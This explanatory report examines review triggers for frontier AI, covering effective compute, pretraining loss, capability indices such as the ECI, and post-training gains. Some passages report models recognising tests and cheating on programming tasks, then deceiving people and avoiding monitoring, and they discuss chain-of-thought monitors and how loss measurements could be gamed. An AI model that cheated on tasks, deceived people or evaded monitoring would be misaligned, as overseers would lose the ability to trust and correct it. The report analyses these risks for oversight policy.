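Many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with compute. The arithmetic so far ignores this and treats an improvement as worth the same factor in training runs of any size. Davidson illustrates scale dependence with mixture of experts, where a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In his made-up numbers, it saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

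A company could easily get its trigger wrong this way. If it tests the technique in a small run of 10²⁰ FLOP, records a multiplier of 1.1, and applies that to a full run of 10²⁵, it understates effective compute by a factor of 3.6, which is nearly a fourfold step. The model could be due for a full set of tests when the company had recorded growth of only 10 per cent.

The main evidence that real methods behave like this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023. They first removed components from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so all the tested changes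 together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave 7.9× rather than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate measurements. A company that calculates its multiplier by multiplying separately measured gains would therefore overstate it.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that took larger runs. Extending the curves to typical 2017 compute budgets, they estimated that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much. By contrast, a modern Transformer's advantage over an early one was small and stayed roughly the same at every size they tried.

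Projected to 2023 compute budgets (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in their data), the efficiency gain from moving from LSTMs to early Transformers was 352×. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected earlier advice that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on, contributed another 3.7×, and all other changes contributed 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The two scale-dependent changes, the move to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study had credited the Transformer with only about a fifth of all progress, though it noted that this might be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

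These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the runs stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, or under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. The projection goes at least four orders of magnitude further, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total a lot. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, the widening gap between the two designs appears in the measurements themselves.

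If benefits vary with scale, m has no single value. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old method with C. The gain depends on both the size of the run and the old method used for comparison. If a developer makes no new discoveries but trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers along the historical trend, its algorithms seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2×.

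The choice of reference affects how often a company would reach a trigger. Gundlach and colleagues assume that physical compute grew about 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, and for the same series of models, a company using the LSTM as its reference would reach a fourfold increase in effective compute every 8.8 months, and one using the ordinary Transformer every 11.8 months.

Even the constant 2× may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers in which the benefit of mixture of experts grows with scale. Their estimates of the benefit differ widely, with one at 7× for runs of 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for runs of only 10²⁰. The benefit of some other methods may shrink with scale. Forethought describes a paper which found that data filtering, the removal of poor text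 before training, helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Forethought also estimates how much of the measured progress depended on bigger runs. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, it puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but at 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. This also matters for fixed legal thresholds, because if small runs gain less from new methods than large runs do, small developers will take longer to reach dangerous capabilities than a uniform efficiency gain of 3× or 6× a year would suggest.

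Davidson replies that frequent measurement keeps the error small. His question is whether automated AI research could set off an explosive acceleration without more chips, but the argument also applies to review triggers. The large distortions arise when researchers compare today's models with a method from many years ago, when models used many orders of magnitude less compute. He guesses that AI companies compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, a period over which compute grows little.

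In his example, the company can compare the full 2026 model with the 2025 curve, but it can also run its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the multiplier is 2.5, instead of the 3.3 from the full-model comparison. The multipliers differ because of scale. If physical compute triples each year, effective compute grows 10-fold a year using the larger multiplier and 7.5-fold using the smaller, so a fourfold trigger fires every 7.2 or 8.3 months, respectively. That one-month difference is tolerable, but the larger multiplier is better for a trigger because reviewers are concerned with the model the company has actually trained.

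The reply works best for a trigger whose reference point moves. If a company measures each new model against the last one it fully tested, the reference method is always recent. A law that set its threshold at some number of effective FLOP relative to 2023 methods would lack this protection, because the comparison would span a longer period each year. Frequent measurement also requires the company to keep training models with its old methods, at sizes large enough to be informative, purely to keep the old curve up to date.

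### How often a fourfold trigger fires

If physical compute grows by a factor of h a year and algorithmic progress by a factor of g, effective compute grows by h × g. The formula for how long a safety buffer lasts then gives the months between triggers at every fourfold increase:

12 × ln 4 / ln(h × g)

The table uses h = 3, the growth in Davidson's example. The last column is for a company that assumes progress of 3× a year, a figure from the literature, instead of measuring its own multiplier. Such a company tests every 7.6 months.

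| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Months between triggers | True growth after 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 7.6 | 4× |
| 6× | 18× | 5.8 | 6× |
| 16× | 48× | 4.3 | 11× |
| 60× | 180× | 3.2 | 26× |

The intervals vary less than the estimates do. Raising the estimate from 3× to 60× multiplies the rate of progress by 20 but makes the trigger fire only about 2.4 times as often, because the interval depends on the logarithm of that rate. A company that is unsure of g could test every three months, which is often enough for every row of the table but requires a bit more than twice as many tests as the slowest row does.

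Underestimating algorithmic progress does more harm than overestimating it. If the company assumes 3× and the truth is 16×, effective compute will have grown more than elevenfold by the time it tests. A safety buffer sized for a fourfold step would have run out more than three months earlier, and the company would see nothing wrong in its records.

The lower rows probably overstate the problem for a company at the frontier. Scher's 16× and 60× rates describe how fast others can reproduce an existing capability, whereas this trigger measures how far a leading developer has moved beyond its own last model. Figures from 3× to 10× are a better fit for frontier progress, and 10× gives an interval of 4.9 months. The catch-up rates are more relevant to the law's fixed thresholds, where the concern is how soon a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP can be reached with less.

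The trigger can fire even if physical compute does not grow. With h at 1, algorithmic progress of 6× a year still increases effective compute fourfold every 9.3 months. This is the main advantage over a raw compute threshold, and it became more important once Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. g would then rise, and a company that kept using last year's value would test later and later relative to the models it was building.

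Even a correctly measured multiplier may not reflect a large change in a particular skill. In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than four months after Claude 3 Opus, until then its most capable model. On an internal test of fixing bugs or adding features in existing software, the new model solved 64 per cent of the problems, compared with 38 per cent for Opus. Yet effective compute had grown less than fourfold, so the trigger did not require a new round of tests. The UK's AI Safety Institute examined the model before release under a separate arrangement.

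Nothing suggests that Anthropic miscalculated. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a rise of ΔS in the capability score corresponds to exp(ΔS/k) times more effective compute. They score Claude 3 Opus at 1.67 and the June 2024 Sonnet at 1.81. With their average k, the difference of 0.14 is equivalent to 2.3 times more compute, and the values of k from their three LLaMA families give between 2.0 and 3.2, all below the 4x trigger. Sonnet improved moderately on Opus across benchmarks in general, but much more in coding. Ho and colleagues see a similar pattern in later Claude models, which do better on a well-known coding benchmark than their overall scores predict and worse on one that relies on images. If Anthropic estimated effective compute from pretraining loss, any coding gain from post-training would not have counted towards the trigger.

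## Pretraining loss and benchmark indices as alternative measures

Nobody can observe the multiplier in effective compute directly, but a developer can avoid estimating it by measuring the results of training instead of the inputs. Pretraining loss measures the base model, before any post-training, and a capability index measures the finished model. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published their companies' loss records and disagreed about how much a safety limit should rely on them.

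### How loss measures a model

Before each token of a text, a base model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that does come next, as Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In natural logarithms, a token the model thought 90 per cent likely has a surprisal of 0.11, one at 50 per cent has 0.69, and one at 10 per cent has 2.30. The sum of the surprisals is the total loss on the text. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, gives the loss per token:

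L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss L is the log-perplexity, so perplexity is eᴸ. At a loss of 0.69 the perplexity is 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it faced two equally likely tokens. The total loss in bits is also the shortest length to which someone could compress the text using the model, which is why some researchers describe language models as compressors.

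Pretraining loss has practical advantages as a review trigger. Developers can calculate it repeatedly during pretraining, before anyone has fine-tuned the model or written a test for it, and Kaplan says it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also has no equivalent of a perfect score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

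### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for loss as a shared measure. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large body of data. If so, progress in compression is the thing to track. Loss also works as a measure regardless of how much of the research AI has done, because it doesn't require knowing how a company arrived at its methods.

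Pachocki supported the argument with OpenAI's own record, although disclosing it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From this trend, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet.

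Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under it, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. They would also adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's auditing methods to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

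Pachocki did not say that the first limit should be 0.70, and three OpenAI employees soon told critics that this was not yet a specific proposal. The range is extrapolated from abilities that researchers matched to loss values only afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore mark where Pachocki expects something important to change, without identifying the dangerous ability that reviewers should look for.

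*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Companies are hard to compare, loss is detached from tests that people can act on, it does not account for advances outside pretraining, and its floor is unknown. The floor exists because no model can predict some text, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a file name. Nobody can say how much further loss could fall from 0.70 without knowing how much of it comes from such text.

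### The break in February 2026

METR analysed the record two days later. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR now gives a range of about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report.

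These rates determine how much time a loss limit would leave. The table starts from the model at 0.76 and assumes that loss keeps falling in a straight line.

| Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the rate before the break | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.088, four times as fast | 8 months | 11 months |
| 0.156, METR's fitted rate | 5 months | 6 months |
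| 0.22, ten times as fast | 3 months | 4 months |

If developers set a limit at 0.70 and start a review at 0.72, the safety buffer would have lasted almost eleven months at the old rate, but it lasts less than seven weeks at 0.156 a year. That is enough time for a normal round of capability tests, but probably not enough to invent a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which is a research problem with no known duration.

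The steep line may not continue, however. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and could then apply its accumulated improvements and use computing capacity it already had. In about March 2026 it trained a model, code-named Spud, that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

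Anthropic's loss record gives this account some support. Its loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. METR suggests this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain Anthropic's apparent speedup, so some of the acceleration may be common to both companies.

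The measurement may also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. In a small set, a few files that resemble newer training data could noticeably lower the average loss. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out. He also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to need fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, the old line looks flatter than it should, which exaggerates the contrast with 2026. The change came in 2024, so it could not have caused the steep fall in 2026.

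### The same text in different tokens

Losses are harder to compare between companies because their tokenizers differ. Two companies' models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,800, the losses per token are about 0.69 and 0.50.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the passage | 900 | 900 |
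| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Loss per token | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Loss per word, for 1,000 words | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loss per byte, for 6,000 bytes | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Company A's model would be inside Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, while company B's would seem to have passed it long ago. Davidmanheim says OpenAI and Anthropic differ greatly in this way because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. A limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are.

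Dividing the total loss by a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer makes losses comparable across tokenizers. Bytes are a better unit than words, because people can disagree about what counts as a word in a line of code. OpenAI employees said the adjustment was easy, and the calculation is indeed simple. Davidmanheim objected partly because he thinks a company that wants a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why its version is unfair.

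The companies also test on different text. Each uses its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves, not the levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, points out. Differences between tokenizers also affect the slopes. If the total loss in the example falls from 900 to 800 for both companies, company A records an improvement of 0.077 per token and company B 0.056. It is safer to compare each company's current rate with its own earlier rate, because the tokenizer's effect cancels out if the company has not changed tokenizers.

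A common limit would need a common test set, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model that has seen a passage in training predicts it well without being any more capable. It would also have to choose the mix of code, prose and other material. A company that trains mostly on code will do better on a set that is mostly code, whichever denominator is used.

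### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes all three.

The most serious problem with using loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model on Anthropic's capability index. Pachocki had conceded the general point, and OpenAI notes in its post that reasoning at length before answering does not reduce a model's perplexity.

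Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast capabilities rise when pretraining loss is held fixed, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75. The result was much the same when perplexity was measured on code, web text or a mixture. If it carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov is not confident about, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into post-training than they have so far, so capabilities could rise faster than the estimate suggests.

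Kaplan's second objection is that a company can make a model's loss look worse, with almost no harm to the model, by changing the training set-up or the format of the evaluation. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its surprisal at the first Z in the test is infinite, although it may be extremely capable at everything else.

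A company could also raise the measured loss more subtly, by altering a model so that it always gives 10 per cent of its probability to meaningless tokens. Every correct token then gets 0.9 times its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss per token. A model with a true loss of 0.65, well past Pachocki's range, would have a measured loss of 0.755. The company could recover the original model by ignoring the meaningless tokens.

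An auditor who knew about this trick could undo it just as easily. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch crude manipulation by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by briefly training the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden. Cases are harder when a company has an honest reason for the change. For example, training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, would worsen its ordinary next-token loss.

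Opinions differ on whether loss is unusually easy to game. In a reply to Davidmanheim, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate, except where a company deliberately sabotages its performance on a known data set. Commercial incentives give some support to Stein-Perlman's view. Companies want high benchmark scores because customers compare them, but customers don't choose models by pretraining loss, so a company loses no business by reporting a higher loss.

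Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to invest more in reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A reinforcement learning environment consists of practice tasks and an automatic reward, and a badly designed one can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

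This objection is strong against a rule that forbids companies from crossing a loss limit, but weaker against one that only requires a review there, because a company that can continue after the review has less reason to redirect its research. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan also points out that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. If the industry later relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, capabilities could rise quickly to near their former trend. Others could also steal the improvements in the meantime.

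### Kaplan's broader set of measures

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic also plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan's list at least begins to address that complaint.

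The additions cover different gaps. Overall capability includes the effects of reinforcement learning. A measure of evasion bears directly on whether people can still supervise the model, the subject of Pachocki's milestones. The speed-up of research matters because a company could obey a limit on each model while quickly getting better at building the next one. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, given the ambiguous evidence METR found at Anthropic in October.

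Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, view loss more favourably than Kaplan does. They analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and conclude that it would help, though less than other ways of slowing AI development. They think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. A lasting slowdown would therefore need more than a perplexity limit. They would also like the standard to restrict algorithmic progress in pretraining, and a reasonable third party to adjudicate it, since Pachocki named no adjudicator.

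Their verdict depends partly on their wish to slow development immediately, so they are not much concerned that loss is not tied to tests people can act on, or that nobody knows how low it can go. Someone designing a review trigger should be more concerned, because reviewers need to know what to examine once the trigger fires.

### From many benchmarks to one score

Anthropic already has a measure of overall capability, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The public index grew out of the *Rosetta Stone* study, in which Ho and colleagues had to work around the limited range of any single benchmark. Very weak models all score near zero on a given benchmark and very strong ones all score near 100 per cent, so it distinguishes only the models in between.

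Their solution uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had answered different questions. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D, on the same scale, and a slope a, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark with an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

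When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model two units below scores 12 per cent. If guessing earns some marks, as on a multiple-choice test, the curve starts at the score expected from guessing instead of zero.

An invented case with three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, shows how the method links tests:

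| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | not tested | 50% |
| Model C | 88% | not tested |

If model A's capability is set at 0, its score of 50 per cent on the easy benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 0 too, and its 12 per cent on the hard benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 2. Model B scored 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 2. Model C's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so it is also 2. Models B and C have no test in common, but they can be compared because model A took both benchmarks.

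With real data, the numbers never match this neatly. A computer starts from rough values for every capability, difficulty and slope, predicts all the known scores, and adjusts the values until the predictions fit those scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. They needed no new tests, because the method can use published scores and works even when some are missing.

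The scale is arbitrary because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose reference points, and the public index sets GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point rise in capability is the same change in C − D anywhere on the scale, but the method does not imply that it is the same increase in danger.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, combines internal and external benchmarks in the same way, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It can estimate a model's score from any subset of these benchmarks. Internal benchmarks can be harder than public ones, and their questions are less likely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders cannot check internal benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on the AECI and 147.06 on Epoch AI's index, so a policy with a trigger at 148 would have to specify which index it uses.

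### Why scores grow uncertain at the top

The S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. An error of one percentage point in a benchmark score, perhaps from a few wrong answers in the marking key, shifts the estimated capability by about

0.01 / (a × p × (1 − p))

where p is the score. With a slope of 1 and a score of 50 per cent, the shift is 0.04 units. At 98 per cent it is 0.51 units, about thirteen times as large. A benchmark that a model has nearly completed therefore contributes little beyond a lower bound on its capability.

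If most benchmarks are in that state, the estimate for the best model depends on the few hard ones that remain. Few models will have scored well on those benchmarks, so the estimates of their difficulties and slopes are uncertain too. The index also becomes narrower. If the last two informative benchmarks both test coding, a new model's score mostly reflects its coding ability, and an equally large gain in biology might hardly change it.

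Epoch AI publishes confidence intervals that indicate the error in its scores. It puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06 (interval 151.28 to 155.05) and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.22 (interval 153.70 to 159.65). The second interval is about six points wide. The best score rose from 144.63 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.55 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year, so six points represents nearly five months of progress. That is long compared with the lead time most reviews can expect.

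A model's score can also change without any change to the model. In another table, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 and a wider interval, from 151.54 to 158.38. The fit estimates every model and benchmark together, so new results for one model can change an older model's score. A trigger set at 153.5 would have fired on this table but not on the other. A policy could avoid that by fixing the version of the index in advance, but it would then need a procedure for adding harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy.

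Trends are easier to measure than single scores, because errors in individual models partly cancel out. Ho and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. That is close to a best case, because the simulation had a single sudden change, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual. Companies can also train a model specifically for the benchmarks, and evaluators who run the same benchmark differently get different scores.

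### When loss and the indices disagree

Pretraining loss and benchmark indices have already diverged twice. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow faster later that year. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed over this period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. A trigger based on pretraining loss would have missed most of that progress.

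In 2026, conversely, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Benchmarks let models write at length before they answer, so better use of those tokens could have raised scores earlier, while loss was almost flat. A later shift in the balance between this kind of progress and reductions in loss could explain why the indices show no break in 2026. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews its research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

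Pooling data from several companies can hide a change in one company's trend on either measure. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread dating from 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that each company accelerated when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. The industry's best score mostly followed OpenAI after OpenAI's acceleration, because OpenAI was then in the lead. A developer that compared itself only with the industry trend could therefore have doubled its own pace in 2025 without departing from that trend. A trigger based on acceleration should also compare each company with its own past models.

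## Capability gains without a new pretraining run

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between 2024 and early 2026, yet its models improved a great deal, largely because of work done after pretraining. A developer can apply more reinforcement learning or fine-tuning to a base model that reviewers have already examined. It can also improve the scaffolding or let the model use more compute on each task, without changing the model's parameters. Any of these changes can bring a system closer to a capability threshold, but they will set off a review only if the quantity that the trigger tracks also changes.

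### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare such improvements. Different improvements help on different tests, and a five-point gain in mathematics can't be compared directly with a five-point gain in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore put all the improvements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain.

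Take a model trained with compute C, and a second model trained with the same compute that also has the improvement. The second model performs better. If a model without the improvement would need compute C′ to match it, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

All the models have to use their compute efficiently, since a badly trained baseline would make any improvement look large.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They worked from published results, which often gave only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. On those tests, the gain from the tools is therefore more than 20. These are some of the other estimates:

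| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Agent that plans, remembers and retries (LATS) | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80× |
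| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

These methods barely change a model's compute count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and then fine-tunes it to use tools as in the first row. The compute counted under the law rises by a thousandth and stays under the threshold. On the tests where tools help, the model now performs like one trained with more than 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well above both the EU's and California's thresholds. The step-by-step prompt and the agent add nothing to the count.

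These figures have serious limits. Most of the gains are narrow, as the InstructGPT row shows, whereas more pretraining tends to help with everything. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, because the published comparisons often did not isolate the improvement being measured, though they thought the estimates were informative as a group. They also did not know how large the gain from combining several improvements would be. A gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one; step-by-step reasoning, for example, usually helps larger models more. The survey is also old, and developers now routinely build tools, instruction-following and long reasoning into their products, so nobody should expect another factor of 20 from adding them again.

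*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) later turned the survey into an annual rate. It estimates that effective compute from pretraining grows more than 10× a year, and cites Davidson and colleagues for post-training improvements that raise the total to more than 30×. A trigger at every fourfold increase would fire every 7.2 months at the lower rate and every 4.9 months at the higher one. If a company left post-training out of its calculation and tested every 7.2 months, effective compute would grow almost eightfold between tests. However, the extra factor of three is based on evidence from 2023 and earlier, and more recent measurements give a better idea of each kind of gain.

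### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Along with Anthropic's loss record, Kaplan published comparisons between models with similar pretraining loss. oaoage tabulates the figures, which use the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost equal to the next two | 130 |
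| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost equal | 140 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 have practically the same loss as GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher and o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of the 22 points between their scores. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, and OpenAI may have post-trained the two differently, but the rate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 30 for loss to account for all 22 points. The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 15 points in the year to March 2026. If points on the two indices are of similar size, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals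 nearly a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's figures, describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring, including in situations unlike any in their training. If reviewers approved a model partly because it behaved well, further reinforcement learning may make that approval unsound even if the model's test scores have barely changed.

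Legal compute totals include reinforcement learning, but it added very little to the totals for the early reasoning models. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimates that training the first ones took roughly 1.01 times as much compute as training the base model. If that holds for o1, a gain of 15.5 points on Anthropic's index came with about 1 per cent more training compute.

The counter becomes more sensitive as reinforcement learning takes a larger share. Let R be the compute for reinforcement learning divided by the compute for pretraining. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold then multiplies total training compute by

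(1 + 10R) / (1 + R)

If R is 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total by only 9 per cent. If R is 0.1, the total rises 1.8-fold. In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its model Grok 4, which would make R about 1. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5, and increases of that size would soon trigger any compute threshold.

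Fine-tuning on selected examples barely increases a model's total training compute. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. If the model's weights are public, someone outside the company can do the fine-tuning, so the developer's records may not include it. Pretraining loss does not reflect fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but a capability index can reflect both if somebody tests the new version.

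### Scaffolding and tools

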